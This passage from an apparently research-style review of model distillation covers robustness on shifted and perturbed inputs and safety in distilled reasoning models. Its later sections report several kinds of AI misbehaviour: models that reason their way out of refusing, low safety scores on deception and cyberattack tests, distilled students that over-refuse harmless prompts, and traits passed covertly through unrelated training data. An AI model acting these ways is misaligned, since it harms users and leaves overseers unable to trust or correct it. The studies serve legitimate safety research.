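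Deep networks are much more flexible, so the argument only suggests why the student's and teacher's boundaries might become similar. To check this, the researchers trained a teacher on handwritten digits that were grey, on coloured backgrounds or on photographs, then distilled it into a student using only the grey ones. On coloured digits, the overlap between the student's and teacher's predicted regions was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for an independent student.

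Robustness transferred weakly from a transformer to a ResNet-type convolutional network, probably because the two designs favour different solutions. The colour result also involves an easier kind of robustness than resistance to attack. A student that matches its teacher on most altered versions of an image will do well when the alteration is random, but an attacker needs to find only one version on which the student and teacher differ.

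### Shifted data for language models

Language models can score well on tests by using shortcuts. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another might learn to predict yes whenever the two share most of their words. This shortcut would fail on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tested whether compression makes this worse in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. They compared BERT-base, an early language model with 109 million parameters, with DistilBERT and MiniLM, two distilled models with 66 million. They added two controls, also with 66 million parameters, that had no teacher: the first six layers of BERT, and a six-layer model pretrained from scratch. They fine-tuned each model separately on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another,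 and FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim. HANS and Symmetric are versions of these tasks on which the usual shortcuts fail.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric (version 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| First six layers, no teacher | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 |
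| Six layers from scratch, no teacher | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |

DistilBERT scored 1.9 points below BERT on MNLI and 8.6 points below it on HANS. Guessing gives about 50% on HANS, so DistilBERT lost almost all of BERT's advantage over chance. But the two models without a teacher lost almost as much on HANS, which suggests that small size explains most of the drop. Distillation kept slightly more of BERT's MNLI accuracy than training without a teacher did, but it didn't help on HANS.

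Du and colleagues conclude that the compression process itself plays a significant role. They measure the drop from ordinary to shifted data as a share of ordinary accuracy, and divide it by the same figure for BERT:

$$F = \frac{(\text{acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})/\text{acc}_{\text{test}}\ \text{(compressed)}}{(\text{acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})/\text{acc}_{\text{test}}\ \text{(BERT)}}$$

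Averaged over three tasks, $F$ was 1.159 for DistilBERT and 1.162 for MiniLM, compared with 1.155 and 1.130 for the controls. These differences are too small to support much of a claim about distillation.

They did find a better way to use the teacher. DistilBERT and MiniLM had imitated BERT on general text, not on these tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then trained MiniLM on its probabilities, MiniLM's HANS score rose from 51.4% to 53.7%, with MNLI unchanged at 83.1%. They then softened the teacher's probabilities most on the easy examples, which are more likely to contain shortcuts:

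$$s_j = \frac{p_j^{\,d}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,d}}$$

On MNLI, the exponent $d$ ranges from 0.5 for the easiest example to 1 for the hardest. If a teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, setting $d = 0.5$ changes them to about 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. The researchers classed examples as easy when the loss on them varied little between five pruned versions of BERT. Softening the teacher's probabilities in this way raised MiniLM to 83.7% on MNLI and 57.8% on HANS, within 2 points of BERT.

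A better signal can't supply robustness that the teacher lacks. BERT, the teacher, was right only 34.7% of the time on one altered set of question pairs, where the task is to say whether two questions mean the same thing. That is worse than random guessing. These models choose from a few labels instead of writing text, so the results may not carry over to current chat models. Tests of distilled reasoners on altered mathematics problems are closer to current use.

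### Distilled code models

The distilled code models in the study Wang cites kept their accuracy but diverged from their teachers on rewritten programs. The study uses MetaCompress, a method that applies metamorphic testing, which checks whether an expected relation holds. For example, renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, so it shouldn't change a model's judgement of the program. Wang reports a performance drop under adversarial attack that was up to 285% greater, and behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy didn't reveal.

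Wang's summary gives no baseline for either figure. The first most naturally means that the student's drop was up to 285% greater than the teacher's. If an attack lowered the teacher from 80% to 76%, a student that also started at 80% would fall by 15.4 points, to 64.6%. If the teacher lost only 0.4 points, the student would lose about 1.5. The 62% could be the share of test cases on which student and teacher behaved differently, or the share of all discrepancies that accuracy failed to reveal. Both figures are maximums, so they don't show how large the difference usually is. They also don't show whether a small code model trained without a teacher would do better.

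### Four remedies

Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), lists four ways to make distillation preserve robustness: use a robust teacher, include adversarial inputs during distillation, add other altered inputs to the training data, or learn from several robust teachers. The list comes from a review of earlier work. The thesis's own experiments test other defences, such as committees of models that vote on an answer.

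For adversarial inputs, Maloyan adds this term to the distillation loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L_{\text{soft}}\big(S(x'),\,T(x')\big)\Big]$$

$B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations of $x$, and $L_{\text{soft}}$ compares the two models' probabilities. ARD uses the teacher's output on the original image as the target, whereas this term uses its output on the altered input. When Goldblum and colleagues tried the altered-input target for images, both clean and robust accuracy fell. For text, it can be the better choice. For example, changing a number in a mathematics problem usually changes the right answer, so the teacher has to solve the altered problem.

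Finding the worst alteration is also harder in text, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Replacing any two words in a 20-word sentence, with ten candidates for each, gives 19,000 versions. Maloyan describes approximate searches that use gradients to suggest replacements or test replacements one at a time. A developer would also have to check that a replacement hasn't changed the meaning.

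Evidence for the four remedies in language models is limited. Du and colleagues found that fine-tuning the teacher on the task helped slightly, but that teacher was not robust. They gained more by softening its probabilities, which isn't one of the four remedies. Hou and colleagues' two-teacher experiment loosely tests adding difficult inputs to training, but it used unanswerable questions, not altered versions of the same question, and its second teacher was deliberately weak. The crops and mirror images used as augmentation, which helped Goldblum and colleagues' students, have rough counterparts in text, such as typing errors and synonyms. Maloyan says that several robust teachers can produce a more robust student than one teacher can, but reports no measurements of this for language models.

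## Distilled reasoners on perturbed mathematics problems

Robustness often fails to transfer when a student isn't trained on altered inputs, and R1's students learned from solutions to ordinary problems. To test reasoning models, researchers alter mathematics problems in four main ways, each of which requires something different from the model.

The question "In how many orders can five friends sit in a row?" is usually solved by multiplying the choices for each chair, $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$. With six friends, the same method gives 720, so a model fails only if it has memorised the answer or makes an arithmetic mistake. If two of the five friends refuse to sit together, multiplying the choices still gives 120, but the right answer is 72, because the two sit side by side in 48 of those orders. Adding the irrelevant fact that one of the five friends cycles to work leaves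 the answer at 120.

In the fourth kind of test, the researcher gives the model the start of a solution with an error in it, such as "There are 5 × 4 = 25 ways to fill the first two chairs". A model that carries on from there gets 150, while a model that checks the line gets 120. (Deleting a necessary number is a different kind of alteration, because it leaves a question that the model should decline.)

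### New numbers and new conditions

Changing the numbers in a very simple puzzle can change whether a model solves it. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The paper tested four versions with different numbers, 60 times each. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Chance can't explain this gap, since a model with a steady 50% success rate would typically stray from it by only about 6 percentage points in 60 attempts.

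The models could answer control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, so neither arithmetic nor family vocabulary was the obstacle. On the versions they found hard, their most common answer was wrong, so majority voting over repeated attempts would not have helped.

DeepSeek-R1's performance also fluctuated across versions of the puzzle, so its students may have copied this weakness. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, reports that the performance of all the distilled reasoning models it tested fluctuated strongly across six variants of a related puzzle. These models still did better on average than non-reasoning models, and those with about 32 billion parameters did much better than ordinary models trained at the largest scales.

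These conclusions compare groups of models rather than each student with its starting model, so they don't show whether distillation made the fluctuations larger. A student can also fluctuate more than its starting model and still be more accurate on every variant. For example, a starting model that is right 5% of the time on all six variants hardly fluctuates, while a student that is right 95% of the time on three variants and 35% on the other three fluctuates a lot.

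*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests the effects of new numbers and new conditions separately, using harder problems. Twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. For each problem, they wrote one version that the original method still solves (the simple change) and one that it doesn't (the hard change). Both versions stay close to the original wording but have a different answer, so a model can't succeed by recalling the original answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

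| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Simple changes did little harm to the strongest models, but hard changes hurt every model. After a hard change, o1-mini lost 15.8 points, or 17% of its original accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 26.5 points, or 73%. (The paper's 16.49-point drop for o1-mini is measured from the simple variants.) The 18 models tested don't include R1 or its students. The models in the last two rows are instruction-tuned relatives of two of the students' starting models, so their results only suggest how fragile small models were before distillation from R1.

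Some of the drop comes from difficulty, because the hard variants need more advanced methods. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see how often the models wrongly applied the original problem's method. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version gives the three an order and requires the second to sit directly between the first and third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

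Simple changes also revealed that some models had learned particular problems. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, scored 32.3% on original problems from MATH's training set but only 7.3% after a simple change. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the change and 7.8% after. Its higher score on the original training problems evidently came from familiarity with them. A student trained on traces that cover well-known problems could show the same pattern, which is a good reason to test R1's students this way.

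A newer test, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, trains a model to write the harder versions. Li and colleagues had 35 language models answer 2,000 questions and estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $d$ for each question from

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 3. The researchers used these estimates to train a second network to judge which of two questions is harder. They then used its judgements as a reward while training Qwen3-8B to rewrite questions, which produced new versions of AIME 2024 and of AMC 2023, an easier competition.

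GPT-5 stayed at 100% on AMC but fell from 93.3% to 86.7% on AIME, a loss of two answers on only 30 questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on lost three AIME answers, falling from 93.3% to 83.3%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from five right answers to one on AIME and from 60.0% to 32.5% on AMC. DeepSeek may have made its 7B student from this model, but the table doesn't include that student, R1, or R1's other students.

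Many of the rewrites add steps or constraints, so a drop in accuracy on them doesn't always mean that a model is fragile. Li and colleagues address this by separately examining rewrites that change only wording, numbers or irrelevant details. On these, models went from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right, which is reasonable evidence that added difficulty doesn't fully explain the drop.

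### Rewrites that make a particular model fail

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests one of R1's students more directly. It introduces a program to search for rewordings that a given model gets wrong. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrites a problem that the target model has solved, then checks whether the meaning is unchanged and whether the target's new answer is wrong. It makes up to 15 rewrites of each problem, in five parallel series of three, using the results of earlier attempts in the same series. A single wrong answer counts as a failure. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the search, and the share of right answers that the search overturned.

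| Model | GSM8K | Share lost | MATH-500 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.4 → 27.5 | 64% | 29.2 → 6.0 | 79% |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 83.1 → 31.9 | 62% | 83.2 → 31.0 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 92.3 → 48.6 | 47% | 81.6 → 44.2 | 46% |

On MATH-500, the distilled model was five times as accurate as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rewritten problems, though its accuracy fell by 52.2 points, compared with 23.2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hou and colleagues interpret this drop, the largest in their study, as a sign that such rewrites significantly disrupt reasoning models. But the rewrites overturned a smaller share of the distilled model's correct answers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct could not have lost 52 points because its original accuracy was only 29.2%.

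Accuracy on altered problems helps in choosing a model, and the drop in points measures how far a benchmark score overstates that accuracy. The distilled model is more accurate on awkwardly reworded problems, but its MATH-500 score overstates its accuracy on them by 52 points, compared with 23 for the other model. On GSM8K, the two models lost nearly the same share of their correct answers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because DeepSeek started this student from Llama-3.1-8B, which Hou and colleagues didn't test. At most, these figures suggest that learning from R1 probably raised accuracy on altered problems, and that the drop grew mainly because there was more accuracy to lose. A model can also get this benefit without imitating R1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning like R1's, started at about the same level as the distilled model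 on MATH-500 and lost a much smaller share of its correct answers on the altered problems.

The method may also be harsher on reasoning models because Hou and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens. A rewording that makes the distilled model reason for longer could push it past the limit, which would count as a failure even if the model would have reached the right answer. Fifteen attempts also give a model many chances to make a random error. The researchers ran a control experiment to check that repetition wasn't causing the failures, but the scores still reflect performance on the worst of several rewordings, not a typical one.

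### Irrelevant sentences

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant sentences that would mislead a model on any problem. They searched on DeepSeek-V3 because R1's long reasoning would have made the search slow. GPT-4o proposed additions to 1,618 problems that V3 could solve, with up to 20 attempts at each, and misled V3 on 574 of them. R1 then failed on 114 of those. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only about 60% of the modified problems still meant the same as the originals. They picked out three additions that don't depend on the problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

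Rajeev and colleagues tested these sentences on 225 other problems. R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%. The error rate of the R1-distilled Qwen-32B rose 2.83-fold, from about 2.8% (inferred from the reported multiple) to 8.0%. They suggest that distillation may have compromised the student's robustness. The student lost more accuracy than its teacher, about 5 points against 3, but its error rate grew by a slightly smaller factor. The experiment did not include Qwen2.5-32B, the student's starting model, so it can't show whether distillation made the student more or less resistant to such sentences.

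The headline increase is also weaker evidence than it seems. It counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If the usual rate is the chance of error in one attempt, three independent attempts with no added sentence would fail at least once in

$$1-(1-0.015)^3 = 4.4\%$$

of cases for R1 and 8.2% for the student. These are almost exactly the reported rates. Taken one at a time, the sentences multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, and the student's by 1.94, 1.24 and 1.24. These increases are modest, and with 225 problems a rate of 1.5% is only three or four errors.

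The effect on length is clearer. With an irrelevant sentence added, the student wrote more than twice as much as for the original problem in 32.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for R1, 9.9% for o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. These figures don't separate the effect of the added sentence from the normal variation in length between attempts at the same problem. But the student was less steady than its teacher, as it was when Fan and colleagues removed a number from the problem.

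### An error in the solution so far

For the fourth alteration, *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a grade-school problem and asked them to finish it. It compared correct and altered beginnings on 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration. The most damaging kind was a false sum. In one problem, 42 + 14 became 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 without comment and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash called a similar error in another problem a typo and worked out the right figure. The table shows accuracy in percent.

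| Model | Correct beginning | False sum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 96 | 61 | 35 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 96 | 3 |

Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line relating the share of accuracy a model keeps on perturbed problems to the logarithm of its size. For every tenfold increase in parameters, that share rose by 0.194 with false sums and by 0.065 with changed units. It barely changed with redundant steps, which hardly hurt models of any size. The sizes of the closed models are guesses, so the slopes are approximate.

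This is an effect of size. The study does not compare any student with its teacher or its starting model, and it groups models by number of parameters, not by whether they were distilled. R1 has about a hundred times as many parameters as its 7-billion-parameter student. On the fitted line, a difference that large lowers the share of accuracy kept by about 0.39, even if distillation has no effect. If the 7B student lost 40 points on this test, that would be about what other models of its size lose, and only a comparison with its starting model could show whether distillation had helped or hurt. Distillation might well have helped, since R1's traces contain many examples of a model checking its own work.

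A comparison within one model family supports the same reading. In *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2025) put three problems in one prompt and asked for the answer to only one, which made the other two irrelevant text. When they asked for the third, the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model fell from 80.7% to 32.5%. The 7-billion version fell from 81.9% to 72.9%, and the 72-billion version only from 88.0% to 86.1%. The smaller models' original scores overstate what they can do alone, because a second model helped by rating their reasoning steps. But all three are instruction-tuned versions of the same design, so size is the most likely reason for the difference.

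*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning, although their task is to find the error in an altered solution, not to finish the solution. Fine-tuning raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 24.1% to 59.0%, and Qwen3-14B's from 14.4% to 81.7% in its best set-up. The benefit of training on distilled explanations depended on the student, apparently because some explanations suited its way of reasoning better than others. The training targeted altered solutions, much as adversarial training targets altered images, so the gains show that developers can teach this kind of robustness, but not that ordinary distillation provides it.

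### Self-distillation on shorter answers

The clearest before-and-after comparison for one of R1's students shows a loss in performance. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) distilled the R1-distilled Qwen-7B again, with the same model, given the solution in its prompt, as the teacher. The tests were standard competition problems absent from the training data, so they measure generalisation to new problems and not resistance to a particular alteration.

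The researchers first tested how hints changed the model's writing on 100 problems it usually got wrong. Without a hint, it was right 30% of the time and wrote 13,054 tokens on average. With a full worked solution in its prompt, it was right 98% of the time and wrote 1,873 tokens. Words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", fell from about 183 per response to 9. A hint with only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning that led to it, shortened responses much less, to 12,036 tokens, and the model was right 78% of the time.

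They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written without a hint and, in a separate run, on 800 written with the full solution. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| After training on unhinted responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| After training on hinted responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

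Both training sets contained only right answers, so a filter for correctness could not have told them apart. Training on the unhinted responses changed little, so learning from its own text didn't harm the model. The hinted responses were short because the model had the solution while it wrote them. A student that learns to write this way answers just as directly without the solution. Zhang and colleagues traced overconfidence in self-distillation to the same kind of hint.

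On-policy self-distillation did less damage. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, one of the methods in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, on a large set of mathematics problems. The model's score fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and by about 15% on AMC 2023. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0% and the AMC score from 89.3% to 91.1%. Giving the teacher only the final write-up of each solution made the drop smaller, but the model still scored lower than before training.

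To test whether the missing expressions of doubt caused the decline, Kim and colleagues penalised ten such words during ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's scores fell, though by less than with SDPO. They regard this as causal evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline. But the penalty also shortened the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from losing the words rather than from having fewer steps.

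SDPO doesn't always have this effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it made Qwen3-8B far more accurate on science questions. Kim and colleagues think the difference lies in the variety of the problems. One chemistry dataset on which SDPO does well has 2,400 questions of only six types, and its test questions are of the same types. The mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the benchmarks test the model on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

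One test used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on between 1 and 512 of the mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, the model quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and its responses became up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shortening began to hurt even the training score. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, scores fell most when the training set was smallest, and even a model trained on the full set scored lower than before self-distillation.

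## Honesty and refusal behaviour in distilled models

Developers usually want an assistant to refuse to help with crimes, admit when it can't do something, and tell users when they are wrong instead of flattering them. Wang points out that a student can copy the style of its teacher's refusals, or even match its overall safety score, and still misjudge which requests are harmful.

### What the training text shows

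Training a student on a teacher's mathematics solutions should not pass on the teacher's refusal behaviour. If one teacher refuses 95% of harmful requests and another, equally good at mathematics, refuses none, 100,000 solutions from each will look alike because the problems give neither a reason to refuse. Students trained on either set should therefore be equally likely to refuse harmful requests. Flattery should not transfer either, because a worked solution rarely involves responding to a user's bad idea. Most of the text used to train R1's students was of this kind.

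Training on such text can also remove the student's existing habit of opening with a refusal when a request is harmful. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that an ordinary chat model must decide whether to refuse before it writes its first token, whereas a reasoning model writes its reasoning first. Suppose the starting model opens 95% of its responses to harmful requests with "I can't help with that". After training on hundreds of thousands of examples that open with reasoning, the student will probably open these responses with reasoning too. It then has to reason its way to a refusal, which its training text rarely showed.

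Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in distilled models, slight differences in the first sentence of the reasoning can determine whether the model refuses, and that models distilled from the same teacher share these patterns. The students therefore seem to inherit a way of starting to reason that affects refusals, rather than a rule about harm.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a related failure in models given reasoning training on harmless mathematics or code. These models can reason their way out of refusing plainly harmful requests, even without a careless teacher.

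### R1's students and the models they started from

The R1-distilled Llama-70B is again the best test of whether distillation removes behaviour the student already had, because its starting model had safety training. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared it with that starting model and with R1. They used 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies (AirBench), 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 requests to run unsafe code, and 200 conversations in which they asked the model to deceive another model into revealing information. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, judged mostly by GPT-4o.

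| Model | AirBench | Cyberattacks | Unsafe code | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests, though on the fourth test the difference was only eight conversations. The student also scored below R1 on AirBench and on unsafe code, so imitating R1 can't fully explain the decline. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning did in earlier work they cite. Nobody fine-tuned the same Llama model on human-written mathematics for comparison, so we don't know how much of the damage comes from R1's text. o3-mini also reasons and was by far the safest model, so reasoning does not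 by itself make a model unsafe.

The average scores hide differences between topics. On AirBench, the starting model was more than 20 points safer than the student on questions about security risks, but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity. The student also refused slightly more harmless requests. Of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it fully refused 11 (4.4%), compared with 6 (2.4%) for the starting model. When asked for Harry Potter's criminal history, the student replied that it had no access to "internal company information".

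Zhou and colleagues found that whether R1 and its student refused a request usually depended on whether they considered safety at all in their reasoning. The models refused when they considered it and judged the request unsafe, but answered when they never considered it.

A study in Chinese found more favourable results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) averaged scores for all six students and for the models it lists as their bases. The students identified risky content less accurately than the bases (74.00% against 76.17%), but they also gave harmful responses less often (3.13% against 5.58%).

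The paper also gives averages over all seven R1 models, which are the six students and R1 itself: 73.63% for identification and 2.78% for harmful responses. If these are simple averages, R1's own figures follow by subtraction:

$$7 \times 73.63 - 6 \times 74.00 \approx 71.4 \qquad 7 \times 2.78 - 6 \times 3.13 \approx 0.7$$

On both measures, the students' average lies between those of their base models and R1, as we would expect if they had learned some of R1's caution, perhaps from the training examples that were not reasoning problems. But most of the students started from models without instruction training, which rarely refused to begin with, and almost any chat training might have lowered their rate of harmful responses. The two studies are compatible if distillation from R1 reduces safety in models that have a lot of it and increases it in models that have little.

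Further safety training raised the students' identification accuracy to 83.12% and cut harmful responses to 1.55%, so a developer can repair much of the loss.

### Distilling refusals across languages

If students lack refusals because the training text lacks them, a developer could add the teacher's refusals to the text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three small models on them. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages absent from the training data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, which was 3.1% for o1-mini. The last column is for students trained on only the simplest refusals.

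| Student | Before | After all responses | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three students gave more unsafe responses after learning from a safer teacher. Across repeated runs, the rise was significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, where most of the lost safe responses became incoherent or irrelevant. Three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters also got worse, by between 0.85 and 8.43 points, so small size doesn't explain the result.

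Zhang and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that many of o1-mini's responses were not plain refusals. A language model classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" examples, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving dangerous help. A small student may learn from these to engage with such subjects, but not to do so carefully. The second is that distillation amplifies the teacher's occasional unsafe answers. The third, which the researchers consider the most important, is that narrow fine-tuning makes a student forget earlier training. As evidence, they report that all three students got worse at grade-school mathematics, by 4.6 to 7.8 points.

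The last column of the table supports the explanations that attribute the lost safety to the training data. With simple refusals only, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0. But this training set also left out the remaining tenth of o1-mini's responses, which may include its unsafe ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of boundary examples from that of copied mistakes. Forgetting seems less likely to be the main cause, because the mathematics scores of Llama and Qwen stayed about as low after the cleaner training, while their safety improved.

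A student that learns only short refusals might also refuse harmless requests. The main results include no harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so they don't show whether Llama and Qwen became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or refused more often overall.

Access to the teacher's probabilities might not have helped. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous study, then under review, in which every form of distillation tested could weaken safety. In that study, methods that use the teacher's probabilities weakened safety about 50% more than methods that use only its text.

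### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The example of the two mathematics teachers assumed that their solutions carry no trace of their attitude to harmful requests. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this assumption can be false, and called the effect subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The text never mentioned cats, yet the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and worked them into other answers. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

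According to *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a review of this research by the software vendor Penligent, Cloud and colleagues also transferred traits through code and mathematical reasoning, and in some conditions transferred harmful behaviour more broadly. Inspecting the data by hand or with a classifier did not reliably reveal the traits. But the transfer depended strongly on the teacher and student having the same or a similar base model.

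A toy example shows why it could matter that a teacher and student share an origin. Suppose a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, continues a number sequence at position $x$ with $u + xv$, and $v$ also sets how strongly it praises cats. The starting model has $u = v = 0$. A teacher with $u = 0$ and $v = 1$ writes $x$ where the starting model would write 0. A student that starts from the same weights as the teacher did and fits the teacher's numbers at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ must end at $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, so it praises cats too. In a student with a different origin, a third weight might control praise for cats, and fitting the numbers would leave that weight unchanged.

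More generally, treat the trait as a small change $\delta$ to the shared starting weights, and let $J(x)$ be the gradient of the model's output on input $x$ with respect to those weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\cdot\delta$. One step of training on the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\Delta$, and

$$\Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\sum_x \big(J(x)\cdot\delta\big)^2 \ge 0$$

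The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models have different weights, $\delta$ does not describe a change to the student, and the guarantee does not hold.

Later work questions how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it in open models to LoRA (fine-tuning through a low-rank adapter). According to Penligent's summary of such work, the effect depended on how many weights LoRA added and on whether the same surrounding text appeared in training and testing, and it vanished when researchers trained all of the model's weights. Even if the effect is limited to LoRA, it would still pose a practical risk because developers often use LoRA.

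R1 and its Qwen and Llama students come from different base models, so subliminal learning probably explains little of what the students learned from R1. It is more relevant to self-distillation and to cases where a developer distils a fine-tuned model into another copy of the same base model.

### Shared origin and reasoning ability

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, August 2026) found that whether teacher and student share a base model also matters for the transfer of ability. The study used on-policy distillation to train R1-distilled Qwen students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Some teachers came from the same base model as the student, usually after further reinforcement learning, and others from a different one.

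When teacher and student had the same origin, students trained only on English mathematics approached the teacher's level on Chinese mathematics, longer problems and programming. Gains also carried over from programming or science prompts to mathematics. When the origins differed, students improved most on the kind of problem used in training. A 14-billion-parameter teacher of different origin was clearly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter teacher of the same origin but produced a much weaker student.

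A weakness also transferred across subjects. JustRL-1.5B, a same-origin teacher, was worse at science than its student, and training on either mathematics or science prompts lowered the student's science score. Students learned as much from problems the teacher failed in all four attempts as from problems the teacher always solved, which suggests that they learned the teacher's general way of responding rather than particular solutions.

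In the comparisons that Li and colleagues emphasise, the teachers of a different origin were also larger than their students, so size may account for some of the gap. If ability and weakness can spread this widely between related models, refusals and honesty might too, but all of these tests measure only ability.

### DeepSeek's selective answers and a finance model

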